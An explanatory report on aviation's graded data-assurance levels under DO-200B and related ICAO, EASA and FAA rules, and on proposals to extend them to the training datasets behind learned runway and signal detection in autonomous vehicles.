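# Aviation's graded data-assurance levels as a model for the data behind learned perception in autonomous aircraft

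## Stored data and learned data in an autonomous aircraft

Civil aviation uses data assurance levels to set how carefully people must handle the data an aircraft relies on, with stricter checking where a wrong value could do more harm. The levels come from a standard that the US body RTCA publishes as DO-200B and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes as ED-76A. They apply to aeronautical data, meaning the navigation, terrain, obstacle and airport-map data that suppliers prepare for use in flight or flight planning. Autonomous aircraft also depend on example images from which software learns to recognise things such as runways. Engineers and regulators have not agreed whether the same grading would suit these images, or what should replace it if not.

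DragonFly, a set of pilot-assistance technologies that Airbus tested on an A350-1000 test aircraft, uses both stored and learned data. In flight tests that Airbus (2023) described, the onboard systems had to handle a simulated crew incapacitation. The aircraft generated a new trajectory that accounted for flight zones, terrain and weather, and communicated with air traffic control and the airline's operations centre. On the ground at Toulouse, it guided the crew to the runway with a dedicated airport map. A planner of this kind needs terrain heights compiled beforehand, because no sensor on a cruising airliner can survey the valleys around a distant diversion airport.

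For the landing itself, DragonFly combined sensors, guidance calculations and computer vision algorithms, according to Airbus' *Could the humble dragonfly help pilots during flight* (2023). It followed a project in which an A350 landed autonomously using image recognition. *Airbus Validates Computer Vision-Based Technologies to Increase Safety Through Automation*, from Airbus' Silicon Valley innovation centre Acubed, dates that landing to 2020. Surveys don't record what a runway looks like from five kilometres out in low sun, so engineers train a model on a large set of pictures in which the runway's position is already known.

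Camera-guided landing is still being researched. Airbus' *Computer vision automated landing and embedded AI for tomorrow's cockpits* (2026) describes the current version as far from commercial certification. Camera guidance is meant to give aircraft an additional, independent source of position, so that they could land automatically at airports without advanced ground equipment.

### What a terrain database holds

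A terrain database is a very large table of ground heights. The *EGPWS Line Maintenance Manual*, written for a widely used ground-proximity warning system, describes the earth's surface as a grid of cells defined by latitude and longitude. Each cell holds the highest terrain altitude within its area, measured above mean sea level. Storing the maximum is cautious, since one sharp peak makes the whole cell count as high ground. The cells vary in size, and smaller ones follow the shape of the land more closely.

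Terrain warning is the most familiar use of stored data. Older warning systems relied on a radio altimeter, which measures height straight down and so gives little notice of a mountainside ahead. In 1997 airlines began to fit Honeywell's enhanced system. SKYbrary's *Terrain Avoidance and Warning System (TAWS)* explains that this system compares the aircraft's position with an almost worldwide database of terrain, obstacles and airports. Honeywell calls the system "enhanced" because it makes this comparison with an internal database. The pilots must respond to the warnings themselves.

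Automatic ground-collision avoidance takes the controls when it predicts an impact. The fighter version, Auto GCAS, makes that prediction from navigation data, aircraft performance and stored terrain. It was built because flying a working aircraft into the ground accounted for 26 percent of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The F-16 pilot loads the elevation data before take-off, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. In flight, the system first warns the pilot with converging chevrons and an audible alert, then pulls up at five g. NASA engineers put a miniature version on a small uncrewed aircraft using an Android phone. In the flights described in Unmanned Systems Technology's *NASA successfully test Auto-GCAS on small UAVs* (2012), it repeatedly pulled up or turned sharply away from rising ground.

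Terrain-referenced navigation uses the same grid to find the aircraft's position. The aircraft measures its clearance above the ground with a radar altimeter and subtracts that from its altitude to get the height of the ground below. Software then searches the stored map for the place that matches a series of these heights. The method helps when satellite signals are missing or jammed. Route planning, as in DragonFly, uses the grid before the aircraft nears the terrain, to rule out paths that would pass too low. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) document *Acceptance of Aeronautical Data Processes and Associated Databases* (2016) also lists synthetic vision, which draws the outside scene for the pilots from stored data, and moving airport maps.

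### Accuracy and integrity

If a surveyor records a 2,437-metre summit as 2,431 metres, the stored height has a fault of accuracy, which is the closeness of a value to the truth. If the surveyor records the height correctly but a file conversion changes 2,437 to 1,437 before the data reaches the aircraft, the fault is one of integrity, because something altered the value after its origin.

A checksum, a short number computed from a file's contents, will almost certainly expose the altered digit, because the file no longer matches the number. It cannot expose the surveyor's six-metre error, which someone can find only by comparing the value with a better source. A database can therefore have excellent integrity and still hold wrong heights, so DO-200B lists accuracy and assurance level as separate qualities of a dataset. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard,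 Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) describes assurance level as confidence that the data "is not corrupted".

### How a camera model learns

Most learned perception for aircraft comes from supervised learning, in which every example carries a label, the answer the model should give. In runway detection the example is an image and the label is the runway's position in it, as a box or as four corners. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out the procedure in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The model produces an output for each example, a cost function measures how far that output lies from the label, and the learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to shrink the difference, as EASA describes it. In symbols, training looks for the parameters θ that make

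(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

as small as possible, where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, f the model, L the cost and n the number of examples. The parameters are just numbers, often millions of them. In the systems at issue here, developers freeze them after training, and the aircraft carries the numbers while the images stay on the ground.

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) presents a public dataset of around 110,000 synthetic images of runways at some 260 airports, rendered by five virtual globes and flight simulators. The labels are computed from the position of the virtual camera and the coordinates of each runway's corners, so nobody has to draw them by hand. In the proposed landing system, one model finds the runway and a further stage locates its corners, from which the aircraft's position can then be calculated using geometry.

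A model can memorise the images in its training set, so its performance on them is a poor guide to how well it will do on other images. Developers therefore measure performance on a test set kept out of training. Bougacha and colleagues divided the airports roughly in half, so that no runway in the test images had appeared in training. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, add a validation set for tuning the model's settings, and propose that a separate quality team hold the test set so that the developers never see it.

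Calibration data tie a measurement to a known reference. A camera needs calibrating before anyone can convert a position in its image into an angle. Developers may also calibrate a model's confidence, so that about nine in ten of the detections it marks as 90 percent certain are correct. The runway dataset needed calibration too, because it began from an open database of runway corners at airports worldwide whose entries usually missed the true corners by a few metres, enough to make a label unusable. Bougacha and colleagues placed a virtual camera above each runway end, located the painted markings and recalculated the coordinates for each image source. Even an exact copy of the open database, with perfect integrity, would have spoiled the labels. Stored and learned data are also less separate than they look, since these labels came from a geographical database.

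The operational design domain (ODD) states the conditions a test result covers, and the result means little without it. In *LARD 2.0*, the aircraft must be between 6,000 and 280 metres short of the runway threshold, within 3 degrees to either side, and on a descent path between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees. The roll limit falls from 30 degrees far from the runway to 10 degrees close to it. The runway must have the striped threshold markings that engineers call a piano. The weather must be ideal, in part because some of the image sources cannot render night or bad weather. This last restriction has more to do with the tools than with flying, and an airline would want it removed. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which uses the LARD images, adds that the aircraft may be inside the approach cone of only one runway. Bougacha and colleagues dropped the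 earlier dataset's limit to single-runway airports because airports with two or more runways handle 80 percent of commercial traffic.

EASA uses "operational domain" for the whole system and "operational design domain" for the learned part, which must be described in finer detail. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that car makers use "operational design domain" for the whole vehicle.

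### Failure categories and design assurance levels

The harm a wrong terrain height can do depends on the system using it. In a warning system, it may delay the alarm, though the pilots might still see the hill. An uncrewed aircraft that relies on automatic avoidance may not pull up. Aviation engineers sort such outcomes into five categories, which the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines for large airliners. Every category except the mildest has a limit on how often the failure may happen. Each category also corresponds to a design assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorously developers must work on the software or hardware concerned.

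| Failure category | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a crew too burdened to rely on; serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in workload; possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
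| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in workload | About 1 in 1,000 or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

The FAA explains the figure in the top row to mean that nobody expects such a failure during the entire operating life of all aircraft of the type. It adds that no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

Engineers can estimate the probability that a pump will wear out, but a programming mistake is present from the first day and causes an error whenever the right inputs arrive. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible or impractical, so it lets manufacturers rely on disciplined development instead. The assurance letter reflects the severity of the possible failure and sets how rigorous that development must be. Under DO-178C, the software standard, this means tracing each requirement to the lines of code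 that fulfil it and to the tests that check those lines.

A severity category applies to the failure of a function in a particular aircraft. Durand and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical landing system. An erroneous pitch angle is catastrophic and calls for level A, while a failure to detect the runway is only major and calls for level C, because the detector is a small part of a larger system and does not move the controls. DO-200B extends this reasoning from equipment to data, with its own levels based on the same safety assessment.

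### Data that code reads, data that shape behaviour

The extension to training data is contentious because of the role the data play. A terrain height is an input to a program written by people. Engineers can read that program and establish, for instance, that it commands a climb whenever the predicted clearance drops below a limit, whatever heights the database contains. Picard and colleagues, whose employers include French aerospace and rail companies, grant that a database may strongly influence what a system does, but the code still defines the range of possible behaviour.

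A runway detector's program mostly multiplies and adds, using numbers learned in training, and no line of its code defines a runway. Picard and colleagues compare the role of the data to that of binary code in a conventional system. Durand and colleagues note that this affects certification, because nobody can trace one parameter among millions to a requirement. EASA (2026) told Asia-Pacific regulators in September that the behaviour of a machine-learning model "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it."

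Werner and colleagues report that, as of February 2026, aviation had no certification process for AI-based systems, and they count DO-200B among the existing standards that fall short. Proposals to fill the gap follow three broad approaches. Picard and colleagues would extend the data standard, keeping its requirements for data quality and processing and adding new ones on matters such as labelling and representativeness. EASA would grade the machine learning constituent, which is one or more trained models together with their input and output processing. It would also require learning assurance, a planned body of work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and the training. Durand and colleagues would treat the trained model as a black box, estimate how often it fails across its ODD, and use conventional software to bound and monitor its output. These approaches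 can overlap, as Durand and colleagues also remark that DO-200B could be extended to machine-learning data.

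## How aviation grades data by the harm a wrong value can do

Under DO-200B, an aircraft's manufacturer grades a terrain height as critical, essential or routine data, according to the category of failure that a wrong value could lead to. The grade determines the data process assurance level (DPAL), which sets how much checking the data need. Critical data need DPAL 1, essential data DPAL 2 and routine data DPAL 3.

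### From a wrong value to an assurance level

EASA's *Certification of aircraft systems with databases* (2019), a memorandum for manufacturers, covers wrong numbers, missing data and data in the wrong format. For each error, the manufacturer has to judge whether a function would misbehave or stop working.

Suppose an airliner plans its own emergency descent from stored terrain data alone. A summit recorded 1,000 metres too low could lead it into the mountain, so the failure is catastrophic and the height data is critical. If a radar altimeter and a separate program could stop the descent in time, the same error might only reduce the safety margin. The FAA therefore links the data process assurance level (DPAL) to a safety assessment of the system's architecture, which shows how much of the risk depends on the data.

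DASA, Australia's defence aviation safety regulator, matches the failure categories with data classes in its rules for flight-planning software:

| Failure category | Design assurance level for software | Data class | DPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | Critical | 1 |
| Hazardous | B | Critical | 1 |
| Major | C | Essential | 2 |
| Minor | D | Essential | 2 |
| No safety effect | E | Routine | 3 |

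The data scale is coarser than the software scale. It treats data that could cause a hazardous failure the same as data that could destroy the aircraft, and its level 2 covers everything from a slight to a significant loss of safety margin. DASA warns that software levels C and D differ notably, so the safety assessment must state the severity that applies to an item of essential data. A tool that is good enough for one set of essential data may not be for another.

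Several systems often share one database, and the most demanding use then sets the required level. In an EASA example, a manufacturer adds a runway-overrun alert that uses the airport database of the aircraft's existing moving map. If a wrong runway length would do more harm in the alert than in the map, the required level rises even though the data have not changed. The FAA does not need to accept a database if errors in it would have no safety effect.

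### ICAO's classes and figures

The names of the three classes come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation. ICAO uses them in Annex 15, its standard for the aeronautical information that governments publish. EUROCONTROL (2018), the European air traffic organisation, quotes the definitions in its specification for data publishers. Data is critical if using a corrupted value would have a high probability of putting the aircraft severely at risk, "with the potential for catastrophe". The probability is low for essential data and very low for routine data.

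These three definitions all describe a possible catastrophe and differ in how likely a corrupted value is to lead to it, whereas the failure categories rank outcomes by severity. The two approaches can rate the height of a remote summit differently. Few aircraft will ever need that height, so a corrupted value will probably do no harm, but an aircraft that relies on it could crash. DASA's definitions include both likelihood and severity.

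ICAO's version suits publishers because, as EUROCONTROL points out, they cannot always assess how others will use the data. They therefore need a class for each kind of item that applies whichever aircraft uses it. EUROCONTROL (2014) provides a harmonised list of the minimum accuracy, resolution and integrity for each data item. A manufacturer then has to check whether the published class is high enough for its own system.

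Traditionally, the chance that a value has become corrupted should be no more than 1 in 10⁸ for data that ICAO classes as critical, 1 in 10⁵ for essential data and 1 in 10³ for routine data. The status of these figures is unclear. EUROCONTROL wrote in 2018 that Annex 15 defines integrity numerically, but the definitions it quotes from the annex contain no numbers. EASA wrote a year later that the integrity of a process "cannot be numerically quantified". It seems safest to read the figures as long-standing targets.

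A terrain file gives an idea of their scale. Suppliers commonly divide terrain into tiles one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude. A degree contains 3,600 arc-seconds, so a tile with a height at every arc-second has 3,601 points along each side, counting both edges. That makes 3,601 × 3,601 = 12,967,201 heights. Multiplying by each rate gives the expected number of altered values:

| Class | Maximum rate | Altered heights expected in one tile |
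|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1 in 10³ | About 13,000 |
| Essential | 1 in 10⁵ | About 130 |
| Critical | 1 in 10⁸ | About 0.13 |

At the critical rate, about one tile in eight would contain an altered height. The calculation does not measure how much harm these values would do, because a change of one metre counts the same as a change of a thousand, and a height in the middle of a plain counts the same as one on an approach path.

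Demonstrating the critical rate by sampling with 95 percent confidence requires finding no alterations in about 300 million values. That is only 23 tiles, which a computer can quickly compare with their originals. But the statistics assume that errors occur independently, and errors from processing faults usually don't. A program that mistakes feet for metres makes every height in the file wrong. If an engineer introduces that fault next month, a check of 23 tiles this month can't detect it.

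EUROCONTROL concludes that such small rates call for a qualitative method, and it borrows the reasoning behind software assurance, which relies on disciplined work instead of a measured failure rate. A DPAL therefore grades effort and has only a loose historical link to an error rate. A supplier that meets DPAL 1 has not shown that fewer than one value in 100 million is wrong.

### Seven data quality requirements

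The assurance level is one of seven data quality requirements (DQRs) that a supplier and a user agree on for a dataset. The others include accuracy, resolution and traceability. Resolution is the size of the steps in which the file records a value. It's easy to confuse with accuracy, but a file can give heights to the nearest centimetre that are ten metres out. Traceability means keeping a record of changes so that an auditor can follow a height in the aircraft back to the original survey.

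Timeliness is confidence that the data apply to the period in which they will be used. It matters more for data about construction cranes than for data about mountains. Completeness is confidence that the dataset includes everything its intended use requires, so a terrain database without Greenland may be complete for an airline that never flies near it. Format is how the data are arranged, such as the order of fields and the units, and it has to match the equipment's requirements.

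The manufacturer has to show that the requirements suit the equipment's function. The operator decides what counts as complete and timely, or accepts the supplier's definitions. For terrain warning systems, the FAA takes its minimum requirements from DO-276C, the companion standard for terrain and obstacle data. The agency has no ready-made requirements for synthetic vision or for terrain drawn behind the attitude indicator, so manufacturers must define their own. An autonomous route planner would presumably need its own requirements too.

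ICAO's requirements for terrain depend on where the ground is. Its published tables divide each country into four areas, with the following main values:

| Area | Ground covered | Spacing of heights | Vertical accuracy | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole country | 3 arc-seconds (about 90 m) | 30 m | Routine |
| 2 | The surroundings of an airport | 1 arc-second (about 30 m) | 3 m | Essential |
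| 3 | Strips beside runways, taxiways and aprons | 0.6 arc-seconds (about 20 m) | 0.5 m | Essential |
| 4 | The approach to runways equipped for landing in very low visibility | 0.3 arc-seconds (about 9 m) | 1 m | Essential |

Area 4 is a strip just short of the runway. An aircraft landing in fog measures its height above this ground by radio altimeter, so an unexpected dip or rise there would make the reading misleading.

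ICAO puts no terrain data in the critical class and classes the data for most of a country as routine. The airliner planning its own emergency descent, however, needed critical data for mountains that could be far from any airport. Its manufacturer could not satisfy the safety assessment by loading the national terrain file alone. It would have to find better data, add checks, or change the design to rely less on terrain heights.

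The table also shows that the scheme is much stricter about integrity than about accuracy, since more careful file handling cannot remove the limits of surveying. ICAO states these accuracies at a confidence level of 90 percent, so about one height in ten may be off by more than the stated amount. In a one-arc-second tile that meets the Area 2 values, some 1.3 million heights could be more than 3 metres out, while the traditional figure for essential data would allow about 130 altered heights.

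### The data chain

A height may pass through several organisations before it reaches an aircraft. The FAA calls this path the aeronautical data chain. Typically, a government publishes the data in its aeronautical information publication, the official reference for flying in that country. A data provider combines it with data from other countries, an avionics manufacturer converts the result for a particular piece of equipment, and an airline loads it. Each organisation tells the one before it what data quality it needs.

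DO-200B divides the processing into six phases, which DASA lists as receive, assemble, translate, select, format and distribute. A terrain supplier might receive national height files, assemble them into one dataset and translate them into a common coordinate system. It would then select the region a customer wants, format it for the customer's equipment and distribute it. Any of these steps can damage the data, and several change it on purpose, which makes damage harder to spot.

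Two kinds of checks apply throughout the chain. Verification compares a step's output with its input and the rules for that step, for example to confirm that a conversion from feet to metres produced the right numbers. Validation checks whether a value fits the thing it is supposed to describe, or whether a dataset suits its intended use. A height that was converted correctly but belongs to the wrong mountain would pass verification and fail validation.

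DO-200B does not aim to ensure the quality of data when a government creates them. The FAA leaves that to other rules, such as ICAO's standards. In Europe, EUROCONTROL's specification covers this earlier stage, from the request for a survey to publication. To show what is at stake, it cites the 1995 crash of American Airlines Flight 965 near Cali, Colombia, where inconsistent data contributed to the pilots' confusion, but it adds that bad data alone have rarely caused an accident.

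### The checks at each level

DASA's rules show what the levels mean in daily work. Its flight-planning software may move data unchanged, reformat them, calculate new values from them, or generate new data with input from the user. DASA lists suitable checks for each task and says how rigorously developers must build the software that carries them out, using the A-to-E scale for airborne software:

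| Check | Task | Software level for critical data | Software level for essential data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-detection code | Moving data unchanged | A or B | C or D |
| Read-back or reversibility check | Any of the tasks | C | D, or the rules for verification tools |
| Independent redundancy | Reformatting, calculating or generating | At least one component at C or D | At least one component at C or D for reformatting; at D or under the rules for verification tools for the other tasks |
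| Logical and semantic consistency checks | Calculating or generating | None stated | None stated |

Routine data need no error detection. Critical and essential data require the same checks and differ mainly in how trustworthy the checking software has to be.

In a read-back, the program writes a file to the device that will carry it to the aircraft, reads it again and compares the two versions. A reversibility check reverses a conversion and compares the result with the original value. If the software has converted 8,000 feet to 2,438 metres, converting back should give 8,000 feet, allowing for rounding. Independent redundancy means doing the same job in two separate ways and comparing the results. It works best when the two programs share no code, because they are then less likely to make the same mistake.

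Consistency checks compare data with what is already known about the world. A logical check might compare the ground height at an airport with the published elevation of its runway. A semantic check looks for values that make no sense, such as ground 12,000 metres above sea level. These are the only checks in DASA's table that could catch a value that was already wrong when it arrived. They catch only errors large enough to look odd, so the surveyor's figure of 2,431 metres for a 2,437-metre summit would pass.

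Under DASA, a developer can also do without these checks by building the processing software itself to level A or B for critical data, or to C or D for essential data, and relying on that to keep errors out. According to DASA, nobody can conclusively demonstrate the absence of design faults, so this option too depends on confidence in the development work.

For its two stricter levels, EUROCONTROL asks for more independence between the person who does a task and the person who verifies it. Depending on the objective, the verifier may be a qualified colleague from the same group or someone from a separate department. The assurance required for a tool or set of written instructions also depends on how much relies on it. For example, a conversion program whose output nobody checks needs more assurance than the same program followed by two independent checks. An organisation can therefore use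 an ordinary commercial database program that it could never certify, provided something else would reveal the program's mistakes.

### How an error-detection code supports a claim of 1 in 10⁸

The usual error-detection code is a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), which is stronger than a simple checksum. The sender treats the file as one binary number and divides it by a fixed number called the generator. The division is done without carrying, so subtracting means comparing two bits and writing 1 where they differ. The sender attaches the remainder to the file. The receiver then divides the file and attached remainder together by the same generator, and a nonzero result means that one or both have changed.

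To send the four-bit message 1101 with the generator 1011, the sender adds three zeros to make 1101000, divides by 1011 and gets the remainder 001, so it transmits 1101001. Dividing an undamaged copy by 1011 leaves no remainder. If the second bit flips in transit, the receiver gets 1001001, and the division leaves a remainder of 111.

In general, mathematicians write the message, generator and remainder as polynomials whose coefficients are 0 or 1. With n check bits,

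R(x) = M(x) · xⁿ mod G(x)

where M is the message, G the generator and R the remainder. If E(x) marks the bits that changed in transit, the receiver misses the damage only when G(x) divides E(x) exactly. A well-chosen generator with 32 check bits catches every burst of damage up to 32 bits long. For a random pattern of damage to a long file, the chance of a zero remainder is about 1 in 2ⁿ.

The probability that a corrupted file gets through is then

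P(undetected) = P(corrupted) × P(zero remainder | corrupted)

A 32-bit check code lets through 1 in 2³² scrambled files, or about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Even if every transfer scrambled the file, fewer than 1 in 10⁸ transfers would leave damage undetected. Over ten such transfers in a row, the chance of undetected damage would still be only about 2.3 × 10⁻⁹. A 24-bit code lets through about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of damaged files, so it meets the 1 in 10⁸ limit only if no more than about one transfer in six damages the file.

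This guarantee is unusually strong, but it covers only changes made between computing the remainder and checking it. If the supplier's software alters a height before computing the remainder, the CRC check will still pass. The randomness assumption also fails for deliberate changes, because anyone who can edit the file can compute a new remainder. The FAA therefore requires separate security measures, which must be stricter for higher DPALs.

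A CRC also cannot protect data through a conversion. Changing feet to metres changes the file, so someone has to compute a new remainder. DASA therefore recommends error-detection codes for data that software moves without change, and other checks for everything else. No similar calculation gives a probability for those other checks, so mathematics supports the figure of 1 in 10⁸ for transmission and storage but not for the whole chain.

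### Mixed levels and data from outside the chain

Suppliers often process data of different assurance levels together, and the FAA recommends applying the strictest level to the whole set. A supplier that wants to apply a lower level to the less important data must keep it separate and protect the stricter set from faults in it. For a terrain file, this could mean processing an entire continent at level 1 because a few valleys require it, or separating and protecting the data for those valleys.

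To avoid wasteful rechecking at each step, the FAA does not require suppliers to validate that data from authoritative sources meet the data quality requirements (DQRs). These sources include a country's aeronautical information publication, official government sources and others that the FAA recognises. The same exemption covers data from a supplier that holds an FAA letter of acceptance for its processes. The FAA still recommends checking the data whenever possible to catch errors.

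Data from any other source must be verified and validated through an approved process before delivery. EASA makes the first data provider that accepts the data responsible for validating them. Airlines may also create tailored data for their exclusive use, such as a special procedure for one airport. The airline remains solely accountable for these data, and the supplier must not pass them to anyone else.

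The authoritative-source rule makes sense for values that a government itself determines, such as the official course of an approach procedure, because the published value is correct almost by definition. A mountain's height does not depend on what the government publishes, so for terrain the rule establishes who is responsible for the value but not whether it is accurate.

Some data meet none of the three levels. The FAA lets a supplier deliver them alongside compliant data if the agreed requirements identify them as "Level 4", which means that they may not satisfy safety objectives. Users must be able to tell Level 4 data from the rest, and the operator must make sure that these data are good enough for the intended use.

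Some errors will still reach users. When a supplier confirms one that could affect safety, it must notify its customers, the FAA and, where applicable, the data's source within 72 hours of learning of it. Recipients must take such alerts into account before using the affected data. The rule does nothing about errors that nobody has found. Airlines also need a procedure for reporting suspected errors to their supplier, since pilots may be the first to notice that a hill is missing from the data.

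### The edge of the standard and its 2024 revision

The FAA's circular on DO-200B, AC 20-153B, excludes some kinds of stored data, including parameter data items, which EASA's memorandum describes as data that influence how software behaves without modifying its executable code. Manufacturers handle these under the software rules. The frozen parameters of a runway detector fit EASA's description better than they fit the definition of aeronautical data. However, EASA invites manufacturers to consider whether ED-76A, or part of it, suits other kinds of databases.

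RTCA and EUROCAE have since revised the standard. RTCA's programme committee approved DO-200C on 27 June 2024, and EUROCAE's *ED-76B* (2024) followed on 8 July. The most visible change is a new level called DPAL 2B, for "Basic", which RTCA (2024) places between levels 2 and 3. Its position suggests it is meant for the less serious end of essential data, where the old scale grouped minor failures with major ones. RTCA also numbered the requirements, clarified several that users had found confusing and added guidance on qualifying software tools. AFuzion, which sells training on the standard, says the advice on how much validation each level needs has also become more flexible.

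American rules do not yet include DO-200C. In June, the FAA (2026) still listed it as awaiting action and estimated a date of 14 September 2027 for the circular that will adopt it. A new edition of the terrain standard, DO-276D, is also in preparation.

In its *Terms of Reference* (2023) for the revision, RTCA told the committee to consider the needs of the joint SAE and EUROCAE group that is writing standards for AI in aviation. But RTCA's summary of the changes in DO-200C lists none for AI.

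## The case for extending the aeronautical data standard to training data

DO-200C adds nothing for AI, so engineers who want an aviation-style standard for training data have to extend DO-200B themselves. Picard and colleagues proposed a way to do so in 2020. They worked for the aerospace companies Safran and Thales, the French railway SNCF, the car-parts maker Continental and the research institute IRT Saint-Exupéry. They wanted dataset rules that would suit any safety-critical system that learns from examples.

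An aeronautical data supplier working under DO-200B agrees on data quality requirements with its customer, follows a written procedure with competent staff and qualified tools, and holds reviews and audits to check that staff followed it. Picard and colleagues consider this practice relevant to learning datasets too, because nobody can show that a collection of images has the right qualities without first defining them and deciding how to check them. Many of the possible faults are also the same. If conversion software swaps the red and blue channels in a batch of runway images, the developer has much the same problem as a terrain supplier whose software treats feet as metres.

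The possible effects of bad data also favour extending DO-200B to training data. The standard already applies to a runway's coordinates when an aircraft reads them from a stored map, so it would be strange to leave the images used to train a runway detector to each developer's habits. Those images influence the detector more than the coordinates influence a map display, and Picard and colleagues warn that small biases in training data can have nearly unpredictable effects on behaviour.

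The group found less to borrow from railway and road-vehicle standards. EN 50128, a standard for railway software, has a procedure for configuration data and highly recommends formal proof at the two strictest safety levels. Engineers can write such proofs because track layouts follow rules they can state, such as that every area of track must connect to the rest, whereas photographs have no such structure. The road-vehicle standard SOTIF calls for developers to reduce bias and distortion in the data they collect, but has no specific advice on how.

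### How a learning dataset differs from a database

Picard and colleagues do not think DO-200B is enough as it stands. They name four differences between the databases it covers and the datasets that developers use in machine learning:

| | Aeronautical database | Learning dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Input to code that engineers can analyse without the data | Largely determines how the system behaves |
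| Source of the requirements | The function that uses the data | Hard to derive, because the algorithm itself comes from the data |
| Completeness | A list, such as every runway and taxiway at every airport in France | A statistical sample, because the possible inputs are usually infinite |
| Relation to the specification | Serves a function that engineers have specified separately | May be part of the specification, or all of it |

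Engineers can calculate how accurate a map must be. If a taxiing aircraft must stay within 3 metres of the centreline, and steering and positioning errors can add up to 2 metres, the map error can be at most 1 metre. No similar calculation gives the permitted error in a runway label, because the effect of label error depends on the trained model, which does not exist until training is over. Halving the label error might improve the detector a great deal or hardly at all.

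The last row of the table needs some explanation. Nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a runway looks like, so the labelled examples serve as the specification, and a wrong label is a mistake in it. This arguably strengthens the case for extending the standard, since engineers have long experience of reviewing specifications. Picard and colleagues apply three of the usual tests. To be valid, every pair of image and label must agree with the intended function before anyone trains on it. To be complete, the dataset must represent all foreseeable conditions. To be innocuous, it must specify nothing beyond the intended function, or any extra function must do no harm to safety. For example, if every picture of a red signal also showed a station platform, the dataset would unintentionally specify that platforms mean stop.

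### A dataset for reading railway signals

The group tried out its approach on a system that reads light signals from a moving train, a task drivers now perform. Using a camera on the train avoids costly changes to the track equipment. The learned part receives a colour image and a box marking where the signal is, and estimates the signal's state. Railways give signalling their strictest safety rating, which Picard and colleagues equate roughly with design assurance level A, so the design has two redundant channels.

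Three documents govern the dataset. The dataset definition standard contains general rules, with about 50 in its first version. It keeps DO-200B's classes of requirements for data quality and data processing, and adds to both. The new qualities include representativeness, absence of outliers and avoidance of redundancy. The new procedures cover collecting and labelling the examples, protecting them against accidental changes, and dividing them into training, validation and test sets.

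One rule requires developers to collect images with equipment as similar as possible to the train's own. Another requires each class of signal to appear in the dataset in the same proportion as in service, unless the developers can justify a difference. If one signal in 50 were red in service, red signals would make up only 2 percent of a proportional dataset, and a developer could reasonably add more for safety.

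The dataset must also be large enough to measure performance with the required confidence. Picard and colleagues suggest estimating its size with Bernstein inequalities, which limit how far an average over a sample is likely to stray from the true average. In a common form, the number of independent test images needed is

n ≥ ln(2/δ) · (2σ² + 2ε/3) / ε²

where ε is the permitted error in the estimate, δ is the chance of exceeding it, and σ² is the variance of the result for a single image, counting a mistake as 1 and a correct answer as 0. If the true failure rate is 1 percent, estimating it to within half a percentage point with 95 percent confidence takes about 3,400 images. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, with a margin of half that rate, the number rises to about 344,000.

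The formula assumes independent images, an assumption that video frames violate. A camera taking 25 pictures a second produces 250 near-copies of the same scene in ten seconds. If a developer splits these between the training and test sets, the test score comes out too high. Picard and colleagues therefore tell developers to keep near-identical images in the same set. Video of an aircraft's approach to a runway would have the same problem.

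The requirement specification applies the general rules to the particular system. Its hardest part is deciding which features of the world matter. SNCF's system must work by day and night, so the light level clearly matters, while the phase of the moon probably doesn't. Drivers know from experience that speed makes signals harder to read, but a camera and a model may be sensitive to things no driver would notice, such as temperature. To avoid missing a feature, the group follows the light from the signal to the sensor and considers everything along the way that could alter the image, including rain, camera vibration and the banking of the track, which tilts the signal in the picture.

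Picard and colleagues want an expert on the application, one on the cameras and one on machine learning to work together on this. They still expect the list of features to change as the model develops.

The verification plan contains a check for each requirement. The published example checks the sun's elevation, which changes the shadows in a scene and can cause lens flare. Software uses the Astropy astronomy library to calculate the sun's elevation from each image's time and GPS position, then counts the images in each elevation band. It compares these counts with the specification, and the error in each band must not exceed 10 percent. If the 10 percent is a share of the target, a requirement for 2,000 images with the sun just above the horizon would allow between 1,800 and 2,200.

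The check covers the whole dataset, takes little effort and can run again each time the dataset grows. It requires a recorded time and place for every image, so Picard and colleagues insist that developers write the verification plan before collecting any data. A developer who downloads a ready-made dataset without those records cannot run the check, and the group calls the use of off-the-shelf data common but bad practice. For qualities that software cannot judge, the plan sets out how many examples people should inspect, what skills the inspectors need and how they should decide.

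Passing the check shows only that the counts are right, though. All 2,000 low-sun images could come from one dry week on one line, and their labels could be wrong. These are reasons to add more checks of the same kind, which the plan allows, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly.

### What EASA took from the data standard

EASA's 2024 concept paper draws directly on DO-200B through its European counterpart, ED-76A. EASA expects developers to write data quality requirements for all the data they use to train and test a model, "starting from ED-76A Section 2.3.2", which covers such requirements, and allowing for the peculiarities of learning. EASA also refers developers to best practice from the certification workgroup of DEEL, a research project. Picard and colleagues thank DEEL's members for their support.

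Most of the list is familiar:

| Quality in DO-200B | EASA's requirement for learning data |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Kept |
| Resolution | Kept |
| Assurance level | Integrity: assurance against corruption in storage, processing or transmission |
| Traceability | Kept |
| Timeliness | Kept |
| Completeness | Kept, together with representativeness |
| Format | Kept where needed |
| No equivalent | Quality of the labels |
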